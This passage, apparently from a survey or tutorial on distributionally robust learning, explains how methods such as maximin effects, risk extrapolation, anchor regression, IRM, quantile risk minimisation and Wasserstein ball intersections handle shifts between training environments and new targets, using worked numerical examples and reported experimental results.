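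Their illustration has two independent inputs with variance 1. The first coefficient is always 1, and the second varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives (1, 1), the average of the coefficients. Its V is 12 when the second coefficient is 6 and −8 when it is −4, where predicting zero would be much better. The hull is the line segment from (1, −4) to (1, 6), and its nearest point to the origin is (1, 0), so the maximin model uses only the first input. Its V is 1 whatever the second coefficient is, while the pooled model's V averages 2.

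If the noise is equal in every environment, minimising the largest squared error in this example would also give (1, 1), because that point is the centre of the segment. Adding an environment with coefficients (1, 20) would move the centre to (1, 8) but leave the maximin effect at (1, 0). More generally, adding an environment never moves the maximin effect further from the origin.

This stability can make the method very conservative. If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero and the model does not use the inputs. A single environment with reversed effects can cause this. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero result as a warning that ordinary regression may be misleading, because for any fitted model, some environment then has effects in the opposite direction.

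The closed form also means the method needs little computation. *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) estimates the coefficients separately in each group and changes only how they are averaged. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) gives confidence regions that are valid for large samples.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied the method to minute-by-minute returns on the euro-dollar exchange rate, using 60 predictors and more than half a million training observations. They divided the training period into three equal blocks, a division they described as rather arbitrary, and treated each block as an environment. Least squares predicted well early in the training period but much worse in the later test period. The maximin model performed more steadily and held up in the test period.

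## How can a set reach targets that no mixture of training environments matches?

To reach targets that no mixture of training environments matches, a set can extrapolate the differences among those environments beyond their observed range, or let specific parts of the data-generating process change by a limited amount. A modeller can also treat the environments as a random sample and aim for good performance in most new ones.

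### The distance to the nearest mixture

Suppose that 30% of patients at hospital 1 and 50% at hospital 2 are over 65, and that patients in the same age group are alike at every hospital. In any mixture of the two hospitals, between 30% and 50% of patients are over 65. A new hospital with 70% lies outside the mixture set, although its share is 20 percentage points above hospital 2's, just as hospital 2's is 20 points above hospital 1's. Targets outside the set are common because m environments differ in at most m − 1 independent directions, while the distribution of something as complex as a scan can change in thousands of directions.

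Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, bound a model's loss on such a target. They assume that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and that each environment has a fixed rule for labelling inputs. The target loss is then at most the sum of four terms:

- the average of the environment risks, with the weights of the mixture nearest to the target
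- the distance from the target's inputs to that mixture
- the largest distance between any two training environments
- the average difference between the target's labelling rule and the weighted average of the environments' rules

Any two models from the chosen class define a region of inputs where their predictions differ by more than some threshold. The distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any such region. A change in the inputs therefore adds nothing to the bound if it doesn't affect how any two models disagree.

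In the hospital example, suppose the models use only the age group and one model has a loss of 0.10 at both old hospitals. The nearest mixture is hospital 2 alone, and both distances are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound is 0.90. Because the model's losses at the two old hospitals are equal, its loss must be the same in both age groups, so its actual loss at the new hospital is also 0.10.

The bound can be loose even for a target inside the mixture set. If all environments share one labelling rule, the risk on a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the environment risks, but the bound adds the largest distance between environments. More varied environments can bring the nearest mixture closer to the target, but they can also increase this largest distance.

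Without data from the target, a modeller can't calculate how far the target is from the nearest mixture. Albuquerque and colleagues instead reduce the distances among the training environments, by training a network to represent inputs so that a classifier can't tell which environment they came from. This can backfire when disease rates differ among hospitals, because it pushes the model to predict the same rate everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem.

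### Risk extrapolation

The hospital with 70% older patients is a weighted combination of the other two if weights can be negative. Twice the distribution of hospital 2 minus that of hospital 1 has 2 × 50% − 30% = 70% older patients. Krueger and colleagues enlarge the mixture set in this way. The weights still sum to one, but each may fall to a lower limit w, which can be negative. For m environments, the largest weighted combination of the risks is

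(1 − m·w) × the largest risk + w × the sum of all the risks.

If each of the m environments gets the minimum weight w, a weight of 1 − m·w is left to distribute. In the worst case, all of it goes to the environment with the largest risk. Setting w = 0 gives group DRO.

In the running example with w = −1, the formula is three times the largest risk minus the sum of the risks. At t = 0.05 the risks are 0 and 0.8, so the score is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. At t = 0.25 both risks are 0.4, so the score is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The best forecast is therefore 0.25, as in group DRO.

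The score of 1.6 comes from putting a weight of 2 on B and −1 on A. These weights would give the value 0.05 a probability of −1, so 1.6 is not the loss at any possible hospital. Negative weights produce a real distribution only when the environments overlap enough. In the age example, the result is a real distribution up to weights of 3.5 and −2.5, where the share of older patients reaches 100%.

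#### How equal risks emerge

The same score can be written as

largest risk + (−w) × the sum of the gaps between the largest risk and each environment's risk.

As w becomes more negative, the gaps between the environments' risks matter more, and in the limit only models with equal risks in all environments have a finite score. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to add a penalty on the variance of the risks, which also requires equal risks in the limit as the penalty's weight grows.

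The main illustration is Coloured MNIST, an artificial task built from images of handwritten digits. The model has to decide whether a digit is in the range 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape has an error rate of 25% in every environment. A model that uses only colour does better in training, with error rates of 20% and 10% in the two environments, but its error rate rises to 90% in the test environment, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed.

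Group DRO selects colour because its largest training error is 20%, compared with 25% for shape. Risk extrapolation scores colour at 0.20 − 0.10w and shape at 0.25, so it selects shape when w is below −0.5. The test environment combines the training environments with weights of 8 and −7. At w = −7, the score for colour is 0.90, which equals its error rate in the test environment.

In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, group DRO reached 22.3% test accuracy, while the two forms of risk extrapolation reached 66.1% and 68.7%. Some of the reported results used settings tuned on the test environment. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, on a benchmark version of the task, the variance penalty did no better than ERM.

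#### When equal risks are the wrong aim

On Coloured MNIST, risk extrapolation chooses a model that is worse than the alternative in both training environments. Group DRO can't strictly prefer such a model because its weights are never negative. Risk extrapolation's choice helps if the alternative's losses differ between environments because it relies on an unstable pattern, but does harm if they differ because one environment is noisier.

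Suppose hospital 2's diagnoses are unreliable, so that a good model has risks of 0.10 at hospital 1 and 0.72 at hospital 2. A poor model has a risk of 0.80 at both. With w = −1, the good model scores 2 × 0.72 − 0.10 = 1.34 and the poor one scores 0.80, so risk extrapolation selects the poor model. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their method performed poorly on simulated tasks with unequal noise. The modeller cannot tell from the environment risks alone whether a gap comes from noise or from an unstable pattern, so other information is needed.

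Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks can identify the causal relationship between inputs and outcome. For linear models, their theorem requires at least three different interventions on every input variable. It also assumes that the data include all the causes of the outcome, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the noise is the same everywhere.

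### Anchor regression

Extrapolating whole distributions can produce negative probabilities. Anchor regression avoids this by extrapolating shifts in the variables themselves. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that observed variables called anchors shift a linear system and that nothing in the system influences them. An anchor can be a label for the environment, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. The model can make predictions without it.

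For a linear model with coefficients b, the method divides the prediction error into the part that a linear regression on the anchors explains and the remainder. It then minimises

average squared remainder + γ × average squared anchor part.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor regression objective with parameter γ equals the worst-case mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data, and are up to about √γ times as large as those seen in training.

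One of their examples shows why. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden cause, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If we predict Y by bX, the error contains the anchor term (1 − b)A. Its average square is (1 − b)², which the method multiplies by γ. A new environment that shifts X by a fixed amount v instead of by A contributes (1 − b)²v². The two are equal when v² = γ, so the penalty gives exactly the loss under a shift of √γ.

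The best coefficient in this example is b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). Ordinary least squares corresponds to γ = 1 and gives b = 1.67. As γ grows, b approaches 1, the causal effect of X on Y. The causal model leaves H out of its predictions, so it has a larger error when the shift in X is small. The table shows the mean squared error for different shifts in X.

| Shift in X | γ = 0 (b = 2) | Least squares (b = 1.67) | γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Causal model (b = 1) |
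|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Setting γ = 5 gives the best guarantee for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal model does better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Because such large shifts may never occur, Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the causal model unnecessarily conservative for many prediction problems.

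In general, the limit for large γ is the instrumental-variables estimate, a standard tool for estimating causal effects. It equals the causal effect only under further conditions, such as the anchors affecting Y only through X. The guarantee on prediction error holds without these conditions. If the anchors also shift Y or H directly, the set includes those shifts.

The method does not protect against shifts in directions in which the anchors never moved the data. If H rises by 2 in the example above, the causal model's mean squared error is 21, compared with 15.8 for γ = 5 and 10.3 for least squares. Preparing for larger shifts in X has made the prediction worse because X now carries more information about H, so the model should rely on X more.

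Anchor regression is easy to compute because it is ordinary least squares on transformed data. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) extends the method to outcomes that depend non-linearly on the inputs, so the modeller can use random forests or neural networks. The anchors and hidden causes, however, still act linearly.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed to protect neural networks against shifts of any size that leave some relationship between inputs and outcome unchanged. It searches for a representation of the inputs for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. On Coloured MNIST, a representation that keeps the digit's shape and discards its colour meets this condition.

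The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version uses a weaker condition. It penalises a model if multiplying all its predictions by a constant would reduce the loss in some environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can satisfy this weaker condition and still rely on colour.

Kamath and colleagues give a counterexample with two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments, and in 90% in the test environment. With unlimited data, the exact version of IRM has a test loss of 0.18 and ERM has 0.28. The version of IRM with the weaker condition has 0.38, which is worse than ERM, the method it was meant to improve on. They also show that even infinitely many training environments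 may not fix the problem.

The exact version of IRM can also fail when there are too few training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data with some stable features and d unstable features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM recovers the best stable predictor if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, a model that uses only the unstable features can have a lower training risk than the best stable predictor.

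For the non-linear case, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a model that almost minimises the penalised IRM objective and behaves like the stable predictor on the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, this model makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every case. The result extends to penalties on the variance of the risks, so risk extrapolation has the same weakness.

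A hidden cause can also make the causal model fail IRM's condition. In the anchor example, the causal model's error contains 2H, which is correlated with X, so a different coefficient would reduce the loss in each training environment. But the average product of X and this error is 2 whatever the shift in X, so the gradient of the loss at the causal model is the same in every environment. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) builds on this by penalising differences in the gradient among environments.

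The gradient penalty is connected to the same set of combinations with negative weights that risk extrapolation uses. Extra noise in Y raises the loss but leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the penalty also avoids some of the trouble with unequal noise. It can still mislead if the variance of the hidden cause differs among environments, because the gradient at the causal model then differs too.

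### Changing only named mechanisms

The methods so far learn the direction of possible shifts from several environments, but a modeller with data from only one can specify the possible changes directly. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) write the joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions, such as the probability that a doctor orders a test given the patient's age and disease. The modeller chooses which conditionals may change and limits how much each can change, while the rest stay fixed.

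In one example, a model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. The order itself helps predict disease, so the model may fail at a hospital with a different testing policy. Suppose doctors test 20% of healthy patients and 80% of sick ones. If the log-odds of testing can change by up to 0.5 in each group, the set contains policies under which doctors test between 13% and 29% of healthy patients and between 71% and 87% of sick ones. Ages, disease rates and the test's accuracy stay the same.

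Limiting the shift by subpopulation size can be much less realistic. In a simple version of this example, Thams and colleagues used the worst 20% of cases to represent the new testing policy, which resulted in a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

Each distribution in a parametric set is a reweighting of the training data, so the expected loss under a given policy is a weighted average over the training cases. This average becomes unreliable when a few cases have very large weights, and finding the worst policy is a non-convex problem. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation in the shift parameters. Efficient algorithms can maximise this approximation under a limit on the total size of the shift, and a theorem bounds its error.

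Here the method is used to test a fixed model before deployment, not to train a new one. A low worst-case loss is reassuring only about the named changes. If the new hospital also has a different scanner, the model's loss there can be higher than any in the set. A poor choice of conditionals can also create impossible hospitals. For example, if the modeller changes the testing rate given disease but holds fixed the distribution of age given disease and testing, the new policy appears to change the patients' ages.

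### Quantile risk minimisation

Protecting against every possible environment may be too cautious if the worst ones are very rare. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution over environments. They choose the model with the smallest value of s such that

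the probability that a new environment's risk is at most s is at least α.

This value is the α-quantile of the model's risk. At α = 1 it is the worst case, ignoring environments with probability zero, and at α = 0.5 it is the median. At α = 0.9, the modeller accepts that the model's risk may exceed s at one new hospital in ten.

A quantile does not depend on how high the risks are in the excluded environments. Suppose model F has a risk of 0.20 at nine out of ten hospitals and 1.00 at the tenth, while model G has a risk of 0.25 at all ten. With α = 0.9, the quantile is 0.20 for F and 0.25 for G, so the method selects F, whereas group DRO selects G. The criterion is also not a worst case over one fixed uncertainty set, because the excluded hospitals can differ between models. The CVaR of the environment risks is a worst case over a fixed set, which consists of mixtures with a limit on each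 environment's weight.

The modeller has to estimate the quantile from a limited number of environments. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the training risks, which allows a new risk to be larger than any seen in training. If the fitted distribution is normal, the quantile is the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple grows with α and is 1.28 for α = 0.9. The estimate is then about 0.6 for F and still 0.25 for G, so the choice between them reverses. With few environments, the assumed shape of the distribution can matter as much as α.

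As α approaches 1, the penalty on the spread of the risks dominates and the method favours equal risks, as risk extrapolation does. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this limit recovers the causal coefficients under somewhat weaker conditions than in earlier results. The causal model must still have the same risk in every environment, so noise that differs between environments remains a problem.

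The estimated quantile also provably approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of cases in each grow. More cases alone are not enough, because more patients from the same five hospitals do not show how a sixth might differ. On photographs from 243 wildlife cameras, training with α = 0.9 gave a 90th-percentile risk of 1.81 at unseen cameras, compared with 2.73 under ERM.

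The probability holds only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training ones. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true; hospitals, for instance, share funders and suppliers. They suggest selecting 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data, and using the model in hospitals across the country. A convenience sample of university hospitals would not support the same claim about small rural ones, and even a random sample can't represent hospitals that open later under different conditions. When the assumption fails, the modeller can still use α to adjust how conservative the model is, but α no longer gives the share of new hospitals where the model will work.

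## How can several data sources be combined into one set?

A modeller can put a neighbourhood around each source and take the intersection, which contains only the distributions close to all the sources. This makes sense if every source approximates the same target. If the target may resemble any one of the sources, it makes sense to use a single ball that encloses them all. A ball centred at an average of the sources suits a target that lies somewhere between them.

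### Intersecting the balls

Suppose a community hospital has few records but can borrow some from two larger hospitals. If it can bound the distance between its own distribution and each of theirs, then its distribution (the target) lies in the intersection of two balls, one around each larger hospital's distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for Wasserstein balls around the sources' data. Each radius must cover both the shift from that source to the target and the sampling error in the source's data.

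In the running example, environments A and B are 0.4 apart, so type-1 Wasserstein balls of equal radius around them do not meet at any radius below 0.2. An empty intersection means that the assumed radii are inconsistent, because no target can be that close to both sources.

At radius 0.2, the distributions in both balls are exactly those on the interval from 0.05 to 0.45 with mean 0.25. The distances from any point z to 0.05 and 0.45 add up to at least 0.4, and to exactly 0.4 only when z is in that interval. A distribution in both balls has an average distance of at most 0.2 from each endpoint, so all its mass must be in the interval and both averages must be exactly 0.2. Its mean is therefore 0.25.

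This set excludes A and B themselves but contains their equal mixture, along with a hospital where every case has z = 0.25, which no mixture of A and B can match. Every forecast from 0.05 to 0.45 has a worst-case risk of 0.4 over the set, so ERM's forecast of 0.05 looks as good as 0.25. If the target is B alone, the forecast of 0.05 has a loss of 0.8.

The intersection is useful only if the modeller knows something about the shifts. Suppose the community hospital has a small sample of its own but no idea how much the other hospitals differ from it. It could set each source's radius to the measured distance between that source's sample and its own, plus the radius of the ball around its own sample. By the triangle inequality, every source's ball then contains the hospital's own ball, so the intersection is the hospital's own ball. Rychener and colleagues conclude that the other hospitals'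 data then add nothing. A prior belief about the distances can lead to smaller radii, in which case the sources help.

The sets can be of different types. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* suggests a type-∞ Wasserstein ball for a source with bounded measurement noise, a total variation ball for one with outliers, and a type-2 Wasserstein ball for one with a shifted distribution. Divergence balls are harder to intersect, because a standard one contains only reweightings of its own source's cases. Two samples of a continuous quantity almost never share a case, so the intersection is empty at every radius, as it is for A and B.

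### The cost of an exact solution

If a distribution Q lies in every ball, a transport plan leads to it from each source. Each piece of Q's mass at a point z then has one origin in every source. The dual has a price λₖ on moving mass from source k and a number γ for each training case. For every z and every combination of one case from each source, it requires

loss(z) − λ₁c(z, case from source 1) − … − λₖc(z, case from source k) ≤ the sum of those cases' γ values.

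The bound to minimise is a sum over sources, in which each source contributes its λ times its allowed transport cost, plus its average γ. With one source, this is the dual of the worst-case problem over an ordinary transport ball. With several, the constraints cover every combination of one case from each source, so three sources of 100 cases each give a million combinations. Rychener and colleagues turn these constraints into a finite convex program when the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, but the program still grows with the number of combinations.

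There is always a worst-case distribution with at most one more point than the total number of training cases (at most 301 points here), but finding one is hard. For type-2 balls, Rychener and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the balls meet and to give a certificate if they do not. No algorithm can therefore solve all such problems in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Under suitable conditions, the problem is tractable if either the number of sources or the dimension of the outcome is fixed.

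### The affine approximation

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* avoids the combinations by bounding the worst-case risk from above. Choose a function gₖ for each of the K sets so that g₁(z) + … + g_K(z) is at least loss(z) at every z. Any Q in the intersection belongs to every set, so

E_Q[loss] ≤ E_Q[g₁] + … + E_Q[g_K] ≤ the sum of the worst-case expected values of each gₖ over its own set.

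Under mild conditions, the best choice of functions makes this bound exact, but a computer cannot search over all functions. The affine approximation considers only functions of the form

gₖ(z) = tₖ × loss(z) + aₖz + Aₖz²,

where the weights tₖ are non-negative and sum to one, and the aₖ and the Aₖ each sum to zero. (The name refers to the multipliers in the derivation, which are affine; the resulting correction is quadratic.) The static approximation is simpler and sets every Aₖ to zero.

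Without corrections, the bound is the weighted average of the sets' separate worst cases. This equals the worst-case risk over the weighted Minkowski sum, which is the set of mixtures formed by taking one distribution from each set with weights tₖ. The intersection requires a single distribution that belongs to every set, but the separate worst cases may occur at very different distributions. The linear terms penalise differences in these distributions' means, and the quadratic terms penalise differences in their second moments.

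We can calculate all the bounds in the running example. Suppose z lies between 0 and 1, the weights are equal, each radius is 0.2, and the forecast is t = 0.25.

| Method | Bound on the worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Exact intersection | 0.40 |
| Affine approximation | 0.44 |
| Static approximation | 0.54 |
| Minkowski sum | 0.73 |
| One ball of radius 0.2 around the equal mixture | 0.80 |

The paper proves that the bounds always come in this order, although some may be equal. If z could take any value on the line, all four approximations would give 0.80, twice the exact worst-case risk. A quadratic correction would then make one of the two worst cases infinite, and the linear correction would not help.

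The affine approximation is exact when the loss is quadratic, the balls are type-2 and centred on Gaussian distributions with positive-definite covariance matrices, and outcomes can lie anywhere in the space. Only means and covariances matter in this setting, and the corrections control both. The static approximation is exact for linear losses if the Gaussians also share one covariance matrix.

An approximation can return a finite number even when the sets have no distribution in common. It detects this only if the sets' means, or their first and second moments, are incompatible. In the running example, the means are incompatible when the radius is below 0.2, so both approximations detect the problem. In general, the modeller should choose radii large enough that some known distribution belongs to every set.

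### How well intersections perform

In a portfolio problem with 10 assets, the affine bound stayed within 14% of the exact value when the number of sources varied, and within 23% when the sample size varied, in the cases where the exact problem could be solved. The Minkowski and mixture bounds were 33% to 51% too high when the number of sources varied, and up to 101% too high when the sample size varied. With 20 sources, the affine bound was about 52% lower than both. These figures measure tightness, and a tighter bound may not lead to a better decision.

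A second experiment tested the decisions themselves. A coffee shop must stock cups in three sizes for a product with only five weeks of reliable sales data. It also has 27-week histories of four other products, in which the researchers multiplied between 10% and 40% of the observations by four to imitate recording errors. The researchers repeated the experiment with each of the five products as the one with little data. They drew its five reliable weeks at random from its 27 and tested the decisions on the other 22. The table gives the daily profit averaged over the test weeks and the five products.

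| Method | Average daily profit |
|---|---|
| Intersection, affine | 35.1 |
| Ball around the weighted mixture | 31.8 |
| Minkowski sum | 31.8 |
| Intersection, static | 9.9 |
| Ball around an approximate barycentre | −0.7 |
| ERM on pooled data | −21.9 |
| Ball around the pooled data | −22.1 |
| Ball enclosing the sources in a kernel distance | −146.4 |

The affine method did best for every product, but most of its advantage over pooling seems to come from giving the reliable data more weight. The weighted methods gave the five reliable weeks half the weight, while those weeks made up about 4% of the pooled observations. Using a single ball around the weighted mixture therefore earned nearly as much as using the intersection. The static method did much worse than that ball despite its tighter bound. Each method had its own tuned radius, so the ordering of the bounds did not apply.

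The intersection had a clearer advantage when the sources described different features. In a credit-default task, a neural network was trained on noisy moments of the numerical features and a noisy histogram of the categorical ones, both computed from the same hidden records. With 6,000 records, the affine method's test loss was 18% above that of a network trained on the records themselves. The excess was 32% with the moments alone, 35% with the histogram alone, and 36% with the Minkowski sum. When only one summary is used, the worst-case distribution can freely change the features it omits, while a distribution in the intersection has to agree with both summaries.

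In this task, the researchers knew how much noise they had added, so they could choose radii that covered the hidden distribution with high confidence. A modeller facing a real shift has to guess the radii. Rychener and colleagues faced this problem with monthly returns on three sector indices in Europe, the United States and the Pacific. They used 5 to 50 returns from the target region and 5 from another region, then used 5 more returns from the target region to choose the radii. The table shows the range of Sharpe ratios (the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) across the sample sizes.

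| Target | Other source | Ball around target data only | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Europe | 0.094–0.105 | 0.112–0.116 |
| Europe | US | 0.110–0.119 | 0.141–0.151 |
| US | Pacific | 0.088–0.111 | 0.113–0.119 |
| Europe | Pacific | 0.107–0.113 | 0.111–0.145 |
| Pacific | Europe | 0.047–0.059 | 0.028–0.039 |
| Pacific | US | 0.046–0.070 | 0.041–0.046 |

Rychener and colleagues conclude that the intersection helps when the markets are similar, and they believe the European and US markets are. The table only partly supports this explanation, because Pacific data also tended to help when the target was Europe or the United States. With only ten simulation runs per setting, the experiment cannot show why the Pacific portfolios did worse.

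### One ball around all the sources

An enclosing ball contains every source. It also contains every mixture of the sources, because Wasserstein balls around a single centre are convex for the usual transport costs. Some nearby distributions that are not mixtures fall inside it too. The ball therefore protects against a target that matches a single source, whereas a small intersection may exclude such a target.

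The worst-case risk depends on the ball's centre as well as its radius. In the running example, the type-1 ball of radius 0.2 around a hospital where every case has z = 0.25 contains both A and B, and so does the ball of the same radius around their equal mixture. For the forecast 0.25, the worst-case risk on the whole line is 0.4 over the first ball and 0.8 over the second, because the forecast has no loss at the first centre but a loss of 0.4 at the second.

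*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes two enclosing methods from 2026 for problems with no data from the target. One, by Han, estimates the centre and radius of a Wasserstein ball. The other, which lost 146 a day in the coffee experiment, encloses the sources in a ball defined by a kernel distance. A kernel distance may not limit how far probability mass can move, and the worst case in that experiment concentrated on the largest demands in the data. The comparison put this method at a disadvantage because it had to enclose histories that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

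### Balls centred at a barycentre

A Wasserstein barycentre is a distribution with the smallest weighted average transport cost to the sources. With equal weights and squared distance as the cost, the barycentre of A and B puts all its mass at 0.25, whereas their mixture puts half at each original point. If several hospitals' readings follow bell curves with the same spread but different means, their mixture is wider than any of the curves and may have several peaks. Their barycentre is a bell curve with the same spread, whose mean is the weighted average of theirs. The barycentre is the better centre if the new hospital's machine is calibrated somewhere between the old ones, but a poor one if the new hospital treats a mix of their patients.

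Lau and Liu (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters*, propose a ball around this centre. They also consider the set of distributions whose weighted average transport cost to the sources is within a limit. In the running example, with equal weights and a type-1 limit of 0.2, this set contains every distribution between 0.05 and 0.45, including A and B themselves. The intersection at the same radius contains only those with mean 0.25, because it limits the distance to each source separately.

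Lau and Liu argue that intersecting balls can be overly conservative when the sources differ greatly, because a common radius must then be large. But at any fixed radius, the average-distance set contains the intersection, so the intersection is never more conservative. The average-distance set has an advantage only if it can use a smaller radius, for example when one unusual source has a low weight. Lau and Liu also show that a large enough ball around the barycentre contains the average-distance set, so the modeller can use that ball instead and apply existing methods for a single Wasserstein ball.

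The main objection to barycentres is that a tiny change in the data can move the centre a long way. Rychener and colleagues give an example with demands for two products. The demands are equally likely to be (κ, 0) or (1, 1) in source 1, and (κ, 1) or (1, 0) in source 2. The barycentre puts mass at the midpoints between cases in source 1 and cases in source 2, paired one-to-one to minimise the total squared distance.

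If κ is slightly below 0, the optimal pairing matches points with the same demand for product 1, and the midpoints are (κ, 1/2) and (1, 1/2). If κ is slightly above 0, it matches points with the same demand for product 2, and demand for product 1 is (1 + κ)/2 at both midpoints. The best order for product 1 in their newsvendor problem therefore jumps from 0 to about 1/2 as κ passes 0. Using a ball of any radius around the barycentre does not remove the jump.

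Rychener and colleagues prove that the optimal value for an intersection changes continuously with the sources if decisions and outcomes are confined to compact sets, the loss is continuous and the intersection has a non-empty interior. The best decision also changes continuously if it is unique. The interior condition matters when the radii are small. In the running example at radius 0.2, moving A and B even slightly further apart makes the intersection empty.

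Barycentres have other drawbacks. They are NP-hard to compute in general, though tractable for Gaussian sources. With squared distance, the barycentre of finite samples has too little variance on average. With unsquared distance, the barycentre may be unhelpful or not unique. For example, if sources A and B have weights of 80% and 20%, the barycentre is A itself, and if the weights are equal, every distribution between A and B is a barycentre.

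### Mixing only how outcomes depend on inputs

A modeller sometimes has unlabelled inputs from the target, such as scans from a new hospital without diagnoses. These show the new distribution of inputs, so only the relation between inputs and outcomes remains unknown. The modeller can estimate this relation at each source and let the target's be any weighted average of them:

Q(y given x) = β₁P₁(y given x) + … + βₘPₘ(y given x),

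where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Maximin effects already use such mixtures for regression. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to classification.

In the previous section's example, 30% and 50% of patients at the two old hospitals are over 65. The new hospital, with 70%, lies outside the mixture set. The conditional set takes its age distribution from the new hospital's unlabelled records, so it contains the new hospital if patients in the same age group are alike at every hospital. If the disease rate among older patients is 20% at one old hospital and 40% at the other, the conditional set includes any rate between 20% and 40% for older patients at the new one.

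The conditional set does not always contain the plain mixtures. In an equal mixture of the two old hospitals, hospital 2 supplies 62.5% of the older patients but only about 42% of the younger ones. The conditional set uses the same weights at every age, so it may not contain this mixture if the hospitals have different disease rates in both age groups.

With the target inputs fixed, the expected loss is linear in the weights. The worst-case risk is therefore the largest expected loss the model would have if the target's outcomes all followed one source's rule. This is group DRO with every source's rule applied to the same target inputs.

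Kim and colleagues modify this set by keeping the weights within a chosen distance of reference weights, which excludes extreme mixtures. They also let each target input move a limited distance, using a type-∞ Wasserstein ball, because a few unlabelled cases may represent the target poorly.

To estimate the conditional distributions, the method first trains one network on all the labelled data and removes its last layer. It then fits a separate logistic regression for each source to the features from the remaining layers. While training the classifier, the algorithm moves the target cases' features to raise the loss, shifts weight towards the source regressions that raise it most, and updates the classifier to reduce it. The protection depends on these estimated regressions. If a source has no patients like those at the new hospital, its regression must extrapolate, and the uncertainty set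 may contain the wrong diagnoses for them.

The method can also start from a single labelled source by treating random subsamples of it as separate sources. Kim and colleagues justify this by assuming that the source contains hidden subpopulations and that some subsamples will resemble one of them. The subsamples must differ enough to be informative, and large random subsamples would all have nearly the same composition.

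Kim and colleagues tested the method on transfer between collections of digit images, and on Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST. They report that it consistently beat strong baselines, especially when unlabelled target data were extremely scarce. The method uses inputs from the target, so these results do not show how it would perform in domain generalisation, where the modeller has no such inputs.

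## How much does the result depend on which environments are chosen?

A group DRO solution depends only on the environments with the highest risk at that solution, however much data the others supply. A single unusual environment can determine the result. When the uncertainty set consists of mixtures of environments, the choice of environments therefore controls how cautious the decision is, much as the radius does when the set is a ball.

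### Which environments count

Suppose t is the best decision for a mixture set, and environment j's risk at t is below the worst-case risk. A small enough change in t keeps j's risk below the maximum, so j doesn't affect whether such a change would lower the worst-case risk. If the losses are convex, a decision that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so t stays optimal when the modeller removes j. With non-convex losses, removing j can make some distant decision better than t.

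By a similar argument, t remains the best decision when we add an environment whose risk at t is no higher than the current worst-case risk. Any mixture of the existing environments meets this condition, because its risk is a weighted average of theirs. In the running example, group DRO forecasts 0.25 and has a loss of 0.4 on both A and B. Adding a hospital with a 60/40 mix of their cases changes nothing. Neither does adding a hospital where every case has z = 0.30, although no mixture of A and B matches it.

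Adding copies of an environment doesn't change the result either, though it can when every environment gets equal weight. In that case, adding a second hospital like A makes 0.05 the only best forecast.

If we add environment C, where every case has z = 1.05, its loss at the old forecast of 0.25 is 1.6, four times the previous worst case. The best forecast moves to 0.55, halfway between A and C, and the loss on A rises from 0.4 to 1.0. B's loss falls to 0.2, so the modeller could delete B's data without changing the forecast. If C supplied only one case in 10,000, ERM would stay at 0.05, with an average training loss of about 0.16, while group DRO's average would be about 0.84.

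This caution is what the modeller wanted if the model may later serve a hospital like C. But if C is a data-entry error or a clinic that has closed, the model serves patients at A less well to guard against a shift that will never happen. The modeller cannot tell from the data which is the case.

### Small environments

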